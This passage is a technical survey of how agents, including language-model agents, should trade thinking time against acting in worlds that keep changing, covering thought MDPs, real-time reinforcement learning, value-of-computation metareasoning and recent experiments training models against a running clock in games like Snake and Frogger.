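Assistants that work with documents and messages can face the same problem on a scale of minutes. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0's desktop tasks and took about 40 minutes per task in a simulation of its response times, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. In a real office, a colleague could change a shared file in that time. Only some OSWorld 2.0 tasks run live, so these scores largely leave out that risk. Pan and colleagues list another benchmark, Gaia2, which has 1,120 scenarios and a simulated clock. Its environment changes while the model reasons, and it measures how the delay affects performance.

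The risk of overwriting someone else's change, however, depends on the action age of the save, counted from the agent's last look at the file, rather than on the length of the whole task. Suppose that colleagues change a file at random moments, once every two hours on average. The chance of a change during a 40-minute task is about 28%, but an agent that rereads the file 30 seconds before saving has only a 0.4% chance of overwriting something it hasn't seen. Rereading reduces the risk even if the agent reasons no faster.

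An agent can also limit the damage by making its action conditional, as traders do. Suppose an agent sees a share price of $100, judges the share to be worth $101, and needs 19 seconds to decide. If it orders the share at whatever the price has become, it may pay $103. If it sets a limit of $101, it will miss the trade but won't overpay. The limit doesn't protect it against a change in what the share is worth, though. If bad news lowers that to $98 while the agent is still thinking, other traders will gladly sell to it at $101. A file system can offer similar protection by accepting a save only if nobody has changed the file since the agent read it. If a colleague has changed it, the save fails instead of overwriting their work, and the agent has to read the file again.

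## How must the model change when waiting has a price?

The thought MDP needs only one change to describe a snake that keeps moving or a price that keeps changing. Instead of holding the environment state at $s$ during a thought, the environment applies a default action $d$, such as carrying straight on, and moves to a new state $s'$ drawn from $p(s,d)$. The agent collects whatever reward this brings. Meanwhile the thought state changes from $\tau$ to $\tau'$ as before, so a thought is now worth

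$$q_\pi(s,\tau,c)=r(s,d)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim p(s,d)}\left[v_\pi(s',\tau')\right].$$

If the default changes nothing and earns nothing, this is the original $\gamma v_\pi(s,\tau')$. If the default is to repeat the last command, as in Pan and colleagues' games, the environment state must include that command. A thought can also last several steps, in which case the environment applies the default several times before the agent acts. In Snake, GPT-6.1-sol's median response would count as a single thought lasting 21 steps.

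### Two sources of change

The value can change because the agent has a better idea of what to do, or because the world has moved:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[v_\pi(s',\tau')\right]-v_\pi(s,\tau)=\underbrace{v_\pi(s,\tau')-v_\pi(s,\tau)}_{\text{thought gain}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[v_\pi(s',\tau')\right]-v_\pi(s,\tau')}_{\text{drift}}$$

Suppose acting at once is worth 0.5 to a snake. A thought produces the plan "turn left", which would be worth 0.9 if the board had stayed still. By the time the plan is ready, the snake has moved and turning left is worth only 0.2. The thought gain is 0.4 and the drift is −0.7, so the snake ends up 0.3 worse off than if it had acted at once.

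The split depends on the order of the subtraction. If keeping the old plan would be worth 0.4 in the new position, one could also say that the movement took away 0.1 and the thought another 0.2, because "turn left" is a bad plan for the position in which the snake will use it. The total is the same, but the two versions need different experiments. Pausing the game during the thought measures the thought gain as defined above. Making the agent wait equally long without thinking measures the loss from movement alone.

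### When waiting is the best move

An optimal policy may now think, contrary to Proposition 4. Rewards still don't depend on the thought state, so the optimal value $v^*(s)$ is the same in every thought state. Thinking therefore has value $r(s,d)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[v^*(s')]$, the same as choosing the default action $d$. An optimal policy can think in exactly those states where the default action is optimal.

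For a car at a red light, standing still is best, so thinking there delays nothing. An agent with a command for waiting can use it instead and do equally well, but without one, thinking is its only way to wait, so the optimal policy has to think. An agent that is still learning has more to gain from thinking, since it can improve its thought state during the wait without delaying any useful action.

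Training can also reward an agent for thoughts that do nothing. Suppose a delivery robot has to cross a road. If it goes now, it succeeds 40% of the time, but after one step the traffic will have cleared and it will succeed 90% of the time. With $\gamma=0.95$, thinking for one step before crossing is worth 0.855, even if the robot only writes "hmm". The thought gain is 0 and the drift is +0.5. Trial and error reinforces whatever the robot wrote while the traffic passed, and an observer could easily conclude that it had learned to reason before crossing. Having it wait silently for the same time would show that the improvement came from the delay.

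Theorem 5 guaranteed that a selected thought leads to a better thought state. When waiting has a price, this guarantee holds only if the default earns nothing and the drift is zero or negative.

Hanna and Corrado assumed non-negative rewards to prevent stalling, but this assumption is no longer enough when the world moves while the agent thinks. If a robot receives a reward of 0.1 for each step that it stays upright, standing still and thinking forever is worth $0.1/(1-0.95)=2$, more than completing a task that gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. A moving world can also remove the incentive to stall. If every time step in the corridor gives −1, whether the agent moves or thinks, thinking forever is worth −10 and walking from the first cell is worth about −6.1, so the agent walks.

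### How much thinking a risk allows

Suppose an agent has one attempt at a task that pays 1. Each thought halves its chance of failure, which starts at 60%, so after $k$ thoughts it succeeds with probability $1-0.6\times0.5^k$. During each thought, there is also a chance $h$ of a disaster that ends the episode with nothing. With $\gamma=0.95$, thinking $k$ times and then acting is worth

$$V(k)=\left(0.95\,(1-h)\right)^k\left(1-0.6\times0.5^k\right).$$

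| Thoughts | Chance of success | $h=0$ | $h=0.1$ | $h=0.3$ | $h=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.27 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| Best number of thoughts | | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The column for $h=0$ describes the static world, where only the discount gives the agent a reason to stop thinking. The agent should think three times if the risk per thought is below about 3%, twice up to about 13%, once up to about 40%, and not at all above that.

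The agent stops early partly because a better-prepared agent has more to lose in a disaster. At $h=0.3$, the first thought has a gain of 0.30 and a drift of −0.21. The second has a gain of only 0.15 and a larger drift of −0.255, because the agent now has an 85% chance of success to lose.

An agent that can tell safe moments from dangerous ones does better than one that always thinks the same number of times. Suppose half of its decisions come at safe moments ($h=0$) and half at dangerous ones ($h=0.5$). The best fixed number of thoughts is one, which gives an average value of 0.50. Thinking three times at safe moments and not at all at dangerous ones raises the average to 0.60.

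### A separate discount for thinking

The simplest change is to keep the world static and give thoughts their own discount factor. Hanna and Corrado suggested this for thoughts that take less time than actions, but a lower factor can also represent risk. In the example, a 10% chance of disaster has the same effect as a thinking discount of $0.95\times0.9=0.855$ in a static world. Proposition 4 and Theorem 5 still hold with this discount.

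A single discount factor can't represent a risk that is high when a ghost is near and low when it is far away. A separate factor for each state could, but it would shrink the value of every plan by the same proportion, so it couldn't represent a plan going out of date. A factor below 1 also can't account for waiting that helps. To raise the robot's 0.40 to 0.855 without a better thought state, the factor would have to be above 2.

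### Thinking and acting in the same step

Hanna and Corrado call it a natural extension to let thought states and environment states change in parallel. The agent then chooses a pair $(a,c)$ at every step, and the pair is worth

$$q_\pi(s,\tau,(a,c))=r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim p(s,a)}\left[v_\pi(s',\tau')\right].$$

The agent always acts, so there is no default action. In cell 5 of the corridor, an agent in $\tau_0$ can step right and switch to $\tau_1$ at the same time. This is worth $0.9^4$, or 0.656, which is the optimal value, whereas thinking before moving was worth only 0.590. A single round of improvement therefore finds the best behaviour in every cell. The thought does not disappear afterwards, because it no longer delays the agent.

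Thinking takes no time under this repair, which is also its weakness, because the agent never has to weigh another thought against acting sooner. The agent must also have a sensible action ready before it finishes the thought, whereas most language-model agents reason first and then produce a command. The pairs suit an agent with a fast controller that runs alongside its reasoning, but the model doesn't specify where that controller comes from.

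### One step for every decision

Ramstedt and Pal (2019), in *Real-Time Reinforcement Learning*, give the agent exactly one step to choose each action. While it chooses, the environment carries out the action that the agent chose on the previous step. The state therefore has to be a pair $(s,a)$, where $a$ is the action already under way. If the agent now chooses $\hat a$, the pair changes as follows:

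$$(s,a)\;\xrightarrow{\;\hat a\;}\;(s',\hat a),\qquad s'\sim p(s,a).$$

The new choice does not affect $s'$. Suppose a car is accelerating when its software detects a pedestrian and chooses to brake. The car accelerates for one more step before it starts to brake. To choose well, the policy needs an input indicating that the car is still accelerating, because the camera image alone may not show this.

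This real-time MDP is an ordinary MDP with a larger state, and Ramstedt and Pal prove that a policy behaves the same way in it as in the original environment running in real time. They note that this MDP is mathematically the same as a constant one-step delay. They also prove that the real-time framework can represent turn-based games by adding a marker for whose turn it is and letting the environment advance only on every other step, so a static world is a special case of the framework.

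Learning gets harder, though. Ramstedt and Pal found that soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm for controlling simulated bodies, did worse in real-time versions of its usual tasks. The algorithm learns the value of each action in each state, but in a real-time MDP the chosen action affects neither the immediate reward nor the next environment state, so it needs two updates to learn what it previously learned in one. An algorithm they designed around the known delay outperformed soft actor-critic in both the usual and real-time tasks.

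The real-time MDP handles a constant delay well, but it doesn't let the agent choose to think for longer. If a decision takes more than one step, the designer has to split the policy into stages that each fit into a step. If it takes less, the action still waits for the next step. An agent that needs 21 steps of Snake to answer fits this model poorly. The designer could make each step last 14 seconds, but then the agent could steer only once every 21 squares. The designer could instead split the policy into 21 stages, but something else would have to steer during most of them.

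### Choosing how long to plan

Muppidi, Darwish and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Time to Think*, let the agent pick the delay and supply something to steer in the meantime. Their agent has three parts:

- A planner simulates many possible continuations of the game, guided by a neural network. More simulations give better actions but take longer.
- A reflex policy, which is the same network without any simulations, chooses an action in about 2 milliseconds.
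- A gate, a small network trained separately, looks at the position and chooses the number of frames $k$ for which to plan.

Suppose the game is in state $s_0$ when the gate chooses $k$, and number the frames from 0. The reflex policy acts in every frame except the last, when the agent carries out the planned action:

$$a_i\sim\begin{cases}\pi_{\text{reflex}}(s_i) & \text{if } i<k-1\\ \pi_k(s_0) & \text{if } i=k-1\end{cases}\qquad\text{and}\qquad s_{i+1}\sim p(s_i,a_i).$$

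Here $\pi_k(s_0)$ is the planner's choice after $k$ frames of search that began in $s_0$. The rewards along the way count as usual,

$$R_k(s_0)=\mathbb{E}\left[r(s_0,a_0)+\gamma\,r(s_1,a_1)+\dots+\gamma^{k-1}r(s_{k-1},a_{k-1})\right],$$

and the value of a position to the gate, averaged over its choice of $k$, is

$$V(s_0)=\mathbb{E}_k\left[R_k(s_0)+\gamma^k V(s_k)\right].$$

A longer plan leads to a different state $s_k$, which has a lower value if waiting was a mistake. The model has no separate penalty for thinking.

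The planned action depends on $s_0$, which is out of date by the time the action takes effect. In Pac-Man, Tetris and Snake, the planner therefore first simulates the $k-1$ reflex moves, then searches for the best action from the resulting position. This addresses the action age that killed the snake in Pan and colleagues' example, but it needs a perfect simulator of the game, a requirement that Muppidi and colleagues list among their limitations.

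The gate also differs from an agent in a thought MDP because it controls only how long planning lasts. It can't adopt the planner's action without running the planner, so the argument that an optimal agent would act immediately doesn't apply. Nothing carries over from one plan to the next. In the original model, an optimal agent whose thought state reset after each action would never select a thought, but here planning is still worthwhile because the planner can find actions that the gate can't otherwise choose.

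### A clock instead of a moving board

In Speed Hex and Speed Go, the board stays the same while a player thinks, but each player has limited time. The same equations apply if the reflex policy does nothing, so only the clock changes while the agent plans. Each simulation uses one tick. The gate sets the number of simulations per move to 2, 8, 32 or 128 in Hex, and to 16, 32, 64 or 96 in Go.

The drift here comes entirely from having less time for later moves, and its size depends on what happens when the clock runs out. In the main experiments, a player with no time left continues with the reflex policy. Muppidi and colleagues also tried a stricter version of Hex, in which a player who runs out of time loses immediately. This made the task easier for the gate, which could often win by saving time while its opponents ran out.

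All five games gave the gate an advantage over planning for the same length at every decision:

| Game | Best fixed planning time | Its score | Gate's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man | 3 frames | 2,149 | 2,370 |
| Tetris | 3 frames | 27.6 | 45.6 |
| Snake | 1 frame | 14.91 | 16.54 |
| Speed Hex | 128 simulations | 0.43 | 0.58 |
| Speed Go | 64 simulations | 0.51 | 0.59 |

The Hex and Go scores are averages from head-to-head games, so 0.5 means the players were even. The gate also beat simple rules for managing a clock. The best rule in Hex, always using the maximum number of simulations, scored 0.46, and the best in Go, concentrating on the middle of the game, scored 0.50.

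In the first three games, the planner ran 32 simulations per frame whatever the gate chose, so the gate's higher scores came from better timing rather than more computation. This was clearest in Tetris, where its score was 65% higher. The best fixed planning time there was three frames, which the gate never used. It reacted within one frame on nearly empty boards and mostly planned for two or four frames on crowded ones.

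Muppidi and colleagues say the gate plans deeply when the position is dangerous or constrained. This fits Tetris and Snake, but they describe the reverse in Pac-Man, where the gate usually reacted at once when a ghost was close and made its longest plans when the nearest ghost was far away. The split between thought gain and drift explains both patterns, because a crowded Tetris board makes careful placement more valuable, whereas a nearby ghost makes delay more dangerous.

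To check that the simulated delays were realistic, the researchers ran the game on one graphics processor and the planner on another. At 9 frames per second, scores in all three games were close to those in simulation. This agreement depended on fast enough hardware. In Tetris at 12 frames per second, the slowest processor missed its deadline about half the time, compared with 0.014% for the fastest.

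This is the most complete of the four repairs, but it suits tree search better than language models. The planner can stop after a set number of frames and still return the best action it has found, whereas a half-finished chain of thought may contain no usable answer, and the length of a chain is hard to predict. Many language-model agents also lack a competent reflex policy, so while they think they can only stand still or repeat the last command.

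### The value of a computation

Hay and colleagues trace the question of when to stop thinking to 1968, when Matheson and the statistician I. J. Good independently proposed choosing computations by how much they are expected to improve a decision. Good also distinguished type I rationality, which means making the best decision regardless of how much reasoning it takes, from type II rationality, which takes into account the resources that reasoning uses.

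In 1991, Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald turned this into a definition. Let $b$ be the agent's present beliefs, $b'$ its beliefs after a computation $c$, and $U(a\mid b)$ the expected utility of action $a$ given beliefs $b$. In its one-step form, the value of the computation is

$$\mathrm{VOC}(c,b)=\mathbb{E}_{b'}\left[\max_a U(a\mid b')\right]-\max_a U(a\mid b)-\mathrm{cost}(c).$$

The agent performs the computation with the highest value, repeats this until no computation has a positive value, and then acts. *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024) applies the same definition to language models.

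The rule worked well in board games. In *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, Russell and Wefald (1989) used it in an Othello program that soundly beat a standard search while examining far fewer positions. *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control* (Russell, written around 1990 and posted online in 2013) describes a refined version that valued each successor of a position separately. In a test of only eight games against a standard search six moves deep, it won six and examined about one sixtieth as many positions.

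Subtracting a penalty for delay works if delay does the same harm whatever the agent is about to do, but in a moving world it often doesn't. *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources* (Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman, 1989) studies a case closer to the moving thought step. A 75-year-old woman in intensive care has trouble breathing, and a program has to recommend whether to put her on a ventilator. If her lungs are failing, every delay makes treatment less useful, until it is no better than none. If they aren't, an unnecessary ventilator could mean a long hospital stay and a risk of pneumonia.

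By default, she goes untreated while the program computes. Horvitz and colleagues weigh the improvement in the decision against the harm from delay, much as in the split above. They point out that the delay also changes the confidence needed before the program recommends treatment.

Suppose that with failing lungs the outcome is worth 0.8 if the patient is put on the ventilator promptly and 0.2 without it. With healthy lungs it is worth 0.7 with the ventilator and 1 without. The program should recommend the ventilator if the probability of failure is above one third. If a delay reduces the value of treating failing lungs from 0.8 to 0.5, the threshold rises to one half. A program that puts the probability at 40% should recommend the ventilator before the delay but recommend against it afterwards, even if its computation hasn't changed the estimate.

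### Acting to gain time

An agent in a dangerous situation can sometimes act first to make it safer to think. *Planning and Acting While the Clock Ticks* (Coles, Karpas and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an autonomous car with a truck backing towards it. The car should move out of the way immediately and plan its route afterwards.

In the worked example, an agent at $h=0.5$ should act without thinking, for a value of 0.40. Now suppose it can first step aside, which takes one step and reduces the risk to zero. If it then thinks three times before acting, the whole sequence is worth $0.95\times0.79$, or about 0.75. Comparing only the values of thinking immediately and acting immediately would miss this option, because stepping aside helps by making later thinking worthwhile.

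Earlier planners that accounted for passing time still had to finish a plan before they carried out any of it. Coles and colleagues let the planner start an action while it is still searching. A robot cooking dinner, for instance, can put a large pot of water on to boil before it has planned the rest of the meal. The planner may output its actions one by one, as long as it never schedules an action for a time that has already passed.

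The search has deadlines of its own. Suppose line of search $i$ begins at time $t_b$ and gets $t$ units of computing time. The chance that it produces a plan in time is

$$s_i(t,t_b)=\sum_{t'=0}^{t}m_i(t')\left(1-D_i(t'+t_b)\right),$$

where $m_i(t')$ is the chance that it finishes after exactly $t'$ units, and $D_i$ gives the chance that its deadline has passed. If a search finishes after one, two or three seconds with probabilities 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, and the deadline is in 2.5 seconds, it has a 60% chance if it starts now. If it starts a second later, it has a 30% chance. The planner therefore favours searches that are both promising and urgent.

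Starting an action early can also ruin a plan. A poor choice about where to search wastes some effort, but an action can't be undone, and it rules out every plan that would have begun differently. Coles and colleagues therefore count the information further search would provide as a reason to wait. In their tests, starting actions early helped when time was very short.

### Deciding how long to decide

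Deciding whether to think also takes time. In the example with safe and dangerous moments, telling them apart raised the agent's average from 0.50 to 0.60. If this check takes as long as a thought and carries the same discount and risk, the average falls to 0.47, and the agent would do better to think exactly once without checking. Checking is worthwhile only if it takes less than about 70% as long as a thought. But working out whether to check takes more time, and so does deciding whether to work that out, which leads to an infinite regress.

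*Defeasible Decisions*, another paper from around 1990, calls this "Hamlet's problem" and avoids it by accepting that the highest level of reasoning won't be optimal. Horvitz and Breese (1990), in *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*, divide the available time between solving a problem and planning how to solve it. They include the time needed to choose the division, but treat it as a constant.

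Even without an endless regress, finding the best sequence of computations can be harder than solving the original problem. Coles and colleagues note that even a simplified version of dividing planning time among searches with uncertain deadlines is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case efficiently. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) points out that perfect reasoning about reasoning can therefore do worse than none, since a good reasoner may reach the same answer with less work. A small amount of reasoning about reasoning can still do better than either perfect reasoning about reasoning or none at all.

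Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, argue that a designer should look for the best program the agent's hardware can run, rather than ask the agent to find the best deliberation for each decision. That program may use a crude rule for when to stop deliberating, and the rule is justified if no other program would do better overall on the same machine. Comparing programs takes a lot of computation, but the designer does it beforehand, so it doesn't delay the agent's decisions.

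Muppidi and colleagues' gate follows this approach. It learns during training which positions deserve a longer search, so during the game it needs only one pass through a small network, which takes far less time than the search. The regress stops because the agent consults the gate automatically before every plan, without first deciding whether to do so.

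## Can an agent be trained to judge when to stop thinking?

Researchers have trained a small language model to judge when to stop reasoning and act in two simple games. Earlier methods did not leave this judgement to the model. Muppidi and colleagues used a separate gate to set how long a game-playing search runs. Other methods move the slow reasoning outside the game, either by using control scripts or by having a slow model write lessons between games, as Pan and colleagues did.

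Models without such training cope badly. *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (Wen, Ye and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Real-Time Reasoning Gym, three games that keep running while a language model reasons. In Freeway, the agent crosses lanes of traffic and goes back to the start if a car hits it. In Snake, food disappears after a while, and in Overcooked, the agent makes soup with a scripted partner.

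The games measure time in tokens, so the results don't depend on the hardware. Each step of a game lasts as long as it takes to write a set number of tokens, between 4,000 and 32,000. If the agent hasn't chosen an action by then, the game applies a default. For example, the snake keeps going in the same direction, and the cook stands still.

Wen and colleagues compared two kinds of agent. The quick one, DeepSeek-V3, answers without long reasoning and acts at every step. The planner, DeepSeek-R1, reasons for as many steps as it needs and then issues several moves at once. The table gives the average scores, from 0 to 1, over the three games for these two agents and a third that combines them.

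| Difficulty | Tokens per step | Quick agent | Planner | AgileThinker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 32,000 | 0.39 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Medium | 16,000 | 0.39 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| Medium | 8,000 | 0.39 | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| Medium | 4,000 | 0.39 | 0.05 | 0.58 |
| Easy | 8,000 | 0.89 | 0.31 | 0.88 |
| Hard | 8,000 | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.50 |

As the game speeds up, the planner's score falls from 0.92 to 0.05 because the board has changed by the time it moves. The quick agent is never late, but its score falls from 0.89 to 0.15 as the games get harder. In one game of Snake, it went for the nearest food, which made a crash three steps later unavoidable.

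Simply cutting the planner's reasoning short doesn't help. When Wen and colleagues forced R1 to act after 4,000 tokens, it scored 0.01, because an unfinished chain of thought usually contained no valid move.

### Reading someone else's unfinished reasoning

AgileThinker, the third agent in the table, runs both models at once. R1 reasons about a long plan without interruption. Near the end of each step, V3 starts, reads the latest observation and what R1 has written so far, and picks a move. In the Snake example, R1 was still reasoning about an old position but had already worked out that the nearest food was a trap. V3 used this to head for safer food.

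So an unfinished chain of thought can be useful even when it contains no answer, provided another model can read it. V3 also serves as the fast controller that an agent needs to think and act in the same step, as Hanna and Corrado suggested for real-time domains.

AgileThinker isn't always the best of the three. In Snake, the quick agent beats it at 4,000 tokens per step (0.48 against 0.42), and the planner beats it at 32,000 (0.96 against 0.83). When Wen and colleagues used the newer DeepSeek-V3.2 for both roles on hard games, the quick agent was slightly ahead on average at 4,000 tokens per step. AgileThinker also uses more compute than either agent alone, because R1 keeps generating text while V3 selects an action.

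To check that tokens are a fair measure of time, they also ran the games by the clock, with steps of six minutes, roughly how long DeepSeek's service took to write 8,000 tokens. AgileThinker scored 0.88 in Freeway, 0.45 in Snake and 0.89 in Overcooked. The quick agent scored 0.24, 0.37 and 0.57, and the planner scored at most 0.12 in any game. The ranking of the agents therefore doesn't depend on measuring time in tokens. But the games ran slowly, since 100 steps at this pace would take ten hours.

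The programmer also has to decide how to divide each step's 8,000 tokens. The best allowance for V3 was about 5,000 in Freeway and 2,000 in the other two games. That allowance stays the same for the whole game, whether the next car is far away or about to hit the agent.

### What an agent learns when thinking is free

Ordinary training teaches an agent the wrong lesson about how much to reason in a given situation. Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Engagement Process* with a toy problem. An agent receives a task with a deadline and a level of difficulty, then picks one of five ways of deliberating. The slower ones are more accurate.

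They trained one agent in a version where deliberation took no time and another where it used up time before the deadline. They then tested both with time running:

| | Trained with free thinking | Trained with time running |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the slowest way of deliberating | 93.6% | 21.2% |
| Misses the deadline | 79.0% | 0.0% |
| Succeeds | 16.1% | 46.7% |

The first agent acted correctly by the standards of its training, where thinking more was never worse than thinking less. Most language-model agents learn to reason under the same condition. When the tasks came in a chain, so that a slow decision also left less time for later ones, the first agent missed 88.9% of its deadlines and the second missed 3.7%.

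Li, Cao and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems with a stated token budget, rewarding an answer only if it was correct and within the budget. With a budget of 1,000 tokens, the model succeeded 73% of the time. A model trained only for correct answers succeeded 28% of the time, although it was slightly more accurate ignoring the budget. The budget-trained model also wrote more when given a larger budget, averaging 421 tokens with a budget of 1,000 and 1,409 with a budget of 8,000.

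However, this model only has to keep to a limit that somebody gives it, whereas a frog crossing a road has to work out from the traffic how long it can safely think.

### Training against a running clock

In *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026) trained a model to judge when to stop thinking in Snake and in Frogger, another game about crossing a road. They used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B, which has 4 billion parameters. Each game had four tasks, and the researchers kept one for testing. In Frogger, for instance, the agent practised crossing the road and was tested on crossing it and coming back.

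Their method makes three changes to ordinary training.

During training, the game moves on after a fixed number of tokens, whether or not the agent has produced an action. If the agent is still reasoning, it takes no action for that step and may lose the game. The reward therefore depends on both the quality and length of the reasoning, without a separate penalty for length.

Here the harness adds each new state of the board to the context as soon as the game produces it, even while the agent is still thinking. An agent that is planning to step forward can therefore read that a car has moved into its way and change the plan. Normally, a harness adds an observation only after the agent has acted.

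Models can't necessarily make use of an update that arrives while they are reasoning. Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, inserted corrections to mathematics and programming problems while models were working on them. Accuracy fell by up to 60% when the correction came late. In many of the failures, the model doubted that the correction was genuine and kept working on the old problem. Adding a sentence in the model's own voice saying that it had verified the update solved this on easier mathematics, but not on competition problems or programming. When models were asked to hurry, some stopped reasoning within a few tokens and answered wrongly. Wu and colleagues suggested training on simulated interruptions, and a game that keeps running while the model thinks supplies interruptions at every step.

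**The time allowed shrinks gradually.** At the start, the game moves once every 1,600 tokens. The interval then gets shorter every 40 training steps, always by the same proportion:

$$\Delta_n=\Delta_{\text{start}}\left(\frac{\Delta_{\text{end}}}{\Delta_{\text{start}}}\right)^{\frac{40}{640}\left\lfloor n/40\right\rfloor}$$

where $n$ is the training step, out of 640. If the final interval is 50 tokens, each reduction is about a fifth. The agent first has 1,600 tokens, then 1,288, then 1,037, and about 283 halfway through. It can learn to play well while there is plenty of time, and only afterwards has to learn to play quickly.

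Schneider and colleagues added these changes one at a time in Snake. A score of 1 means collecting everything:

| | 200 tokens per move | 100 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Tasks used in training* | | | |
| Trained in a frozen game | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| + running game | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| + observations during reasoning | 0.94 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| + gradually less time | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| *New task* | | | |
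| Trained in a frozen game | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| + running game | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| + observations during reasoning | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| + gradually less time | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.60 |

Training in a running game makes the largest difference at the two higher speeds. Observations during reasoning help a lot at 200 tokens per move but little at 100 or 50, at least without the schedule. Perhaps an agent that starts training with only 50 tokens per move rarely reasons well enough to use what it reads. The experiment can't show whether this is true, because it has no run with the schedule but without the mid-thought observations.

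The results on the new task are less impressive at the highest speed, where the full method scores 0.60, compared with 0.52 for the running game alone. Most of what the agent learns from the schedule at that speed seems to be specific to the tasks it has practised.

AgileThinker did poorly in these tests, averaging 18% of the possible reward on new tasks. The conditions may partly explain this. Its designers gave it at least 4,000 tokens per step and two very large models, whereas here it had 50 to 400 tokens and a 4-billion-parameter model trained in the frozen games.

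### Wrong moves and late moves

An agent in a running game can lose by making a bad move or by failing to move in time. Schneider and colleagues call these logic errors and real-time errors, and counted both in Frogger on the task the agents hadn't practised. One of the agents they compared also trains under time limits, but it has a fixed budget and must always act before the game's next step, however hard the decision is.

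| Trained with | Tokens per step | Too late | Bad move | Won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen game | 400 | 50.8% | 0.0% | 49.2% |
| | 200 | 92.0% | 0.0% | 8.0% |
| | 100 | 99.7% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| | 50 | 100.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Fixed budget | 400 | 0.0% | 2.8% | 97.2% |
| | 200 | 0.0% | 72.2% | 27.8% |
| | 100 | 0.0% | 72.7% | 27.3% |
| | 50 | 0.0% | 75.8% | 24.2% |
| New method | 400 | 3.4% | 2.0% | 94.6% |
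| | 200 | 5.3% | 2.9% | 91.8% |
| | 100 | 11.6% | 0.1% | 88.3% |
| | 50 | 19.0% | 11.7% | 69.3% |

The agent trained in a frozen game never makes a fatal bad move. At the highest speed, this is little evidence of good reasoning, because the agent loses every game when a car hits it before it can make such a move. It is stronger evidence at 400 tokens per step, where the agent wins about half its games.

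The fixed-budget agent does slightly better than the new method at 400 tokens per step, but at 200 it wins only 27.8% of games, while the new method wins 91.8%. Some decisions on this task apparently need more than 200 tokens. With the new method, the agent can let a step or two pass while it thinks if no car is coming, which the fixed budget doesn't allow. At 50 tokens per step, the new method wins 69.3% of games, 45 percentage points more than the fixed-budget agent.

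Some failures don't fit clearly into either category. Pan and colleagues' snake died because it turned left too late. This could count as a logic error, but the reasoning was correct for the board as it stood when the model began thinking.

The two kinds of error are also connected, because the decisions that take longest are often those where reasoning matters most. *Late but Valuable* (Barazandeh, Lundell and Lugo-Martinez, 2026) measured this in simulated decisions about whether to accept or reject a laboratory sample. If the model answered late, the system rejected the sample by default. With a deadline of 2.1 seconds, Claude Haiku 5.5's late answers after thinking would have been worth about 0.25 more than rejecting, while its on-time answers were worth only about 0.05 more. The quick answers were often rejections, which add nothing over the default.

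An agent's performance under a deadline therefore shouldn't be estimated by multiplying the quality of its decisions without a clock by how often it is on time. Suppose half the answers arrive in time and are worth 0.05 each, while the late half would have been worth 0.35 each. The average answer is worth 0.20, so multiplying by one half predicts 0.10, but the agent delivers 0.025 because late answers earn nothing. In Barazandeh and colleagues' main test, this method predicted that thinking would do about as well as answering directly. Thinking actually delivered about half of what was predicted, and less than half of what answering directly delivered.

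### When the world writes into the reasoning

Showing the agent new observations while it reasons breaks two assumptions of the thought MDP at the same moment. In a frozen world, the next context is always the old one plus the chosen token. In Schneider and colleagues' games, it is

$$\text{next context}=\begin{cases}\tau\oplus c & \text{if the game has not moved}\\ \tau\oplus c\oplus o(s') & \text{if it has, with } s'\sim p(s,d)\end{cases}$$

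where $\tau$ is the context so far, $c$ is the token, $d$ is the default action and $o(s')$ is the text that describes the new board. At 50 tokens per step, the original assumptions hold for 49 tokens in a row. On the 50th the world changes, and the token no longer settles what the agent will read next.

Hanna and Corrado's view that thoughts are deterministic in language-model agents holds only if the harness adds nothing to the context until the agent has finished.

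Strictly, the next context becomes random only if the world is random. Frogger's cars move along their rows in a regular way, so an agent could in principle predict the next board, and the current board and token together would still determine the next context. An agent couldn't predict the next state of a road with human drivers, or of a shared file that colleagues may edit.

Redefining the states can also restore determinism, but thinking would still change the environment state. If the thought state contains only the words the agent has written, and incoming observations belong to the environment state, then appending a token has a fixed result again. But the model's next token depends on the order in which the words and observations arrived, and old observations stay in the context after the board has changed. The environment state would have to include a record of all this, and that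 record would change as the agent thinks.

Leaving the observations out keeps the text predictable, but it can violate the thought MDP's assumption that the policy always sees the current environment state. A language model that reads the board and then reasons meets this condition only because the board stays the same. If the position changes and the harness doesn't add the new one to the text, the model has to choose without knowing the current state.

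A small example illustrates the value of the new observation. A frog is planning to step forward. By the time it finishes thinking, there is a 30% chance that a car has moved into the next lane. Stepping forward is worth 0.9 if the lane is clear and 0 if it isn't, and waiting for the car to pass is worth 0.8. An agent that doesn't see the new board steps forward anyway and averages 0.63. An agent that sees it waits when there is a car and averages $0.7\times0.9+0.3\times0.8=0.87$.

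The thought is worth more here because its result isn't fixed. It brings in information about the world, as a simulation does in Hay and colleagues' theory, or a search does in the middle of a chain of thought.

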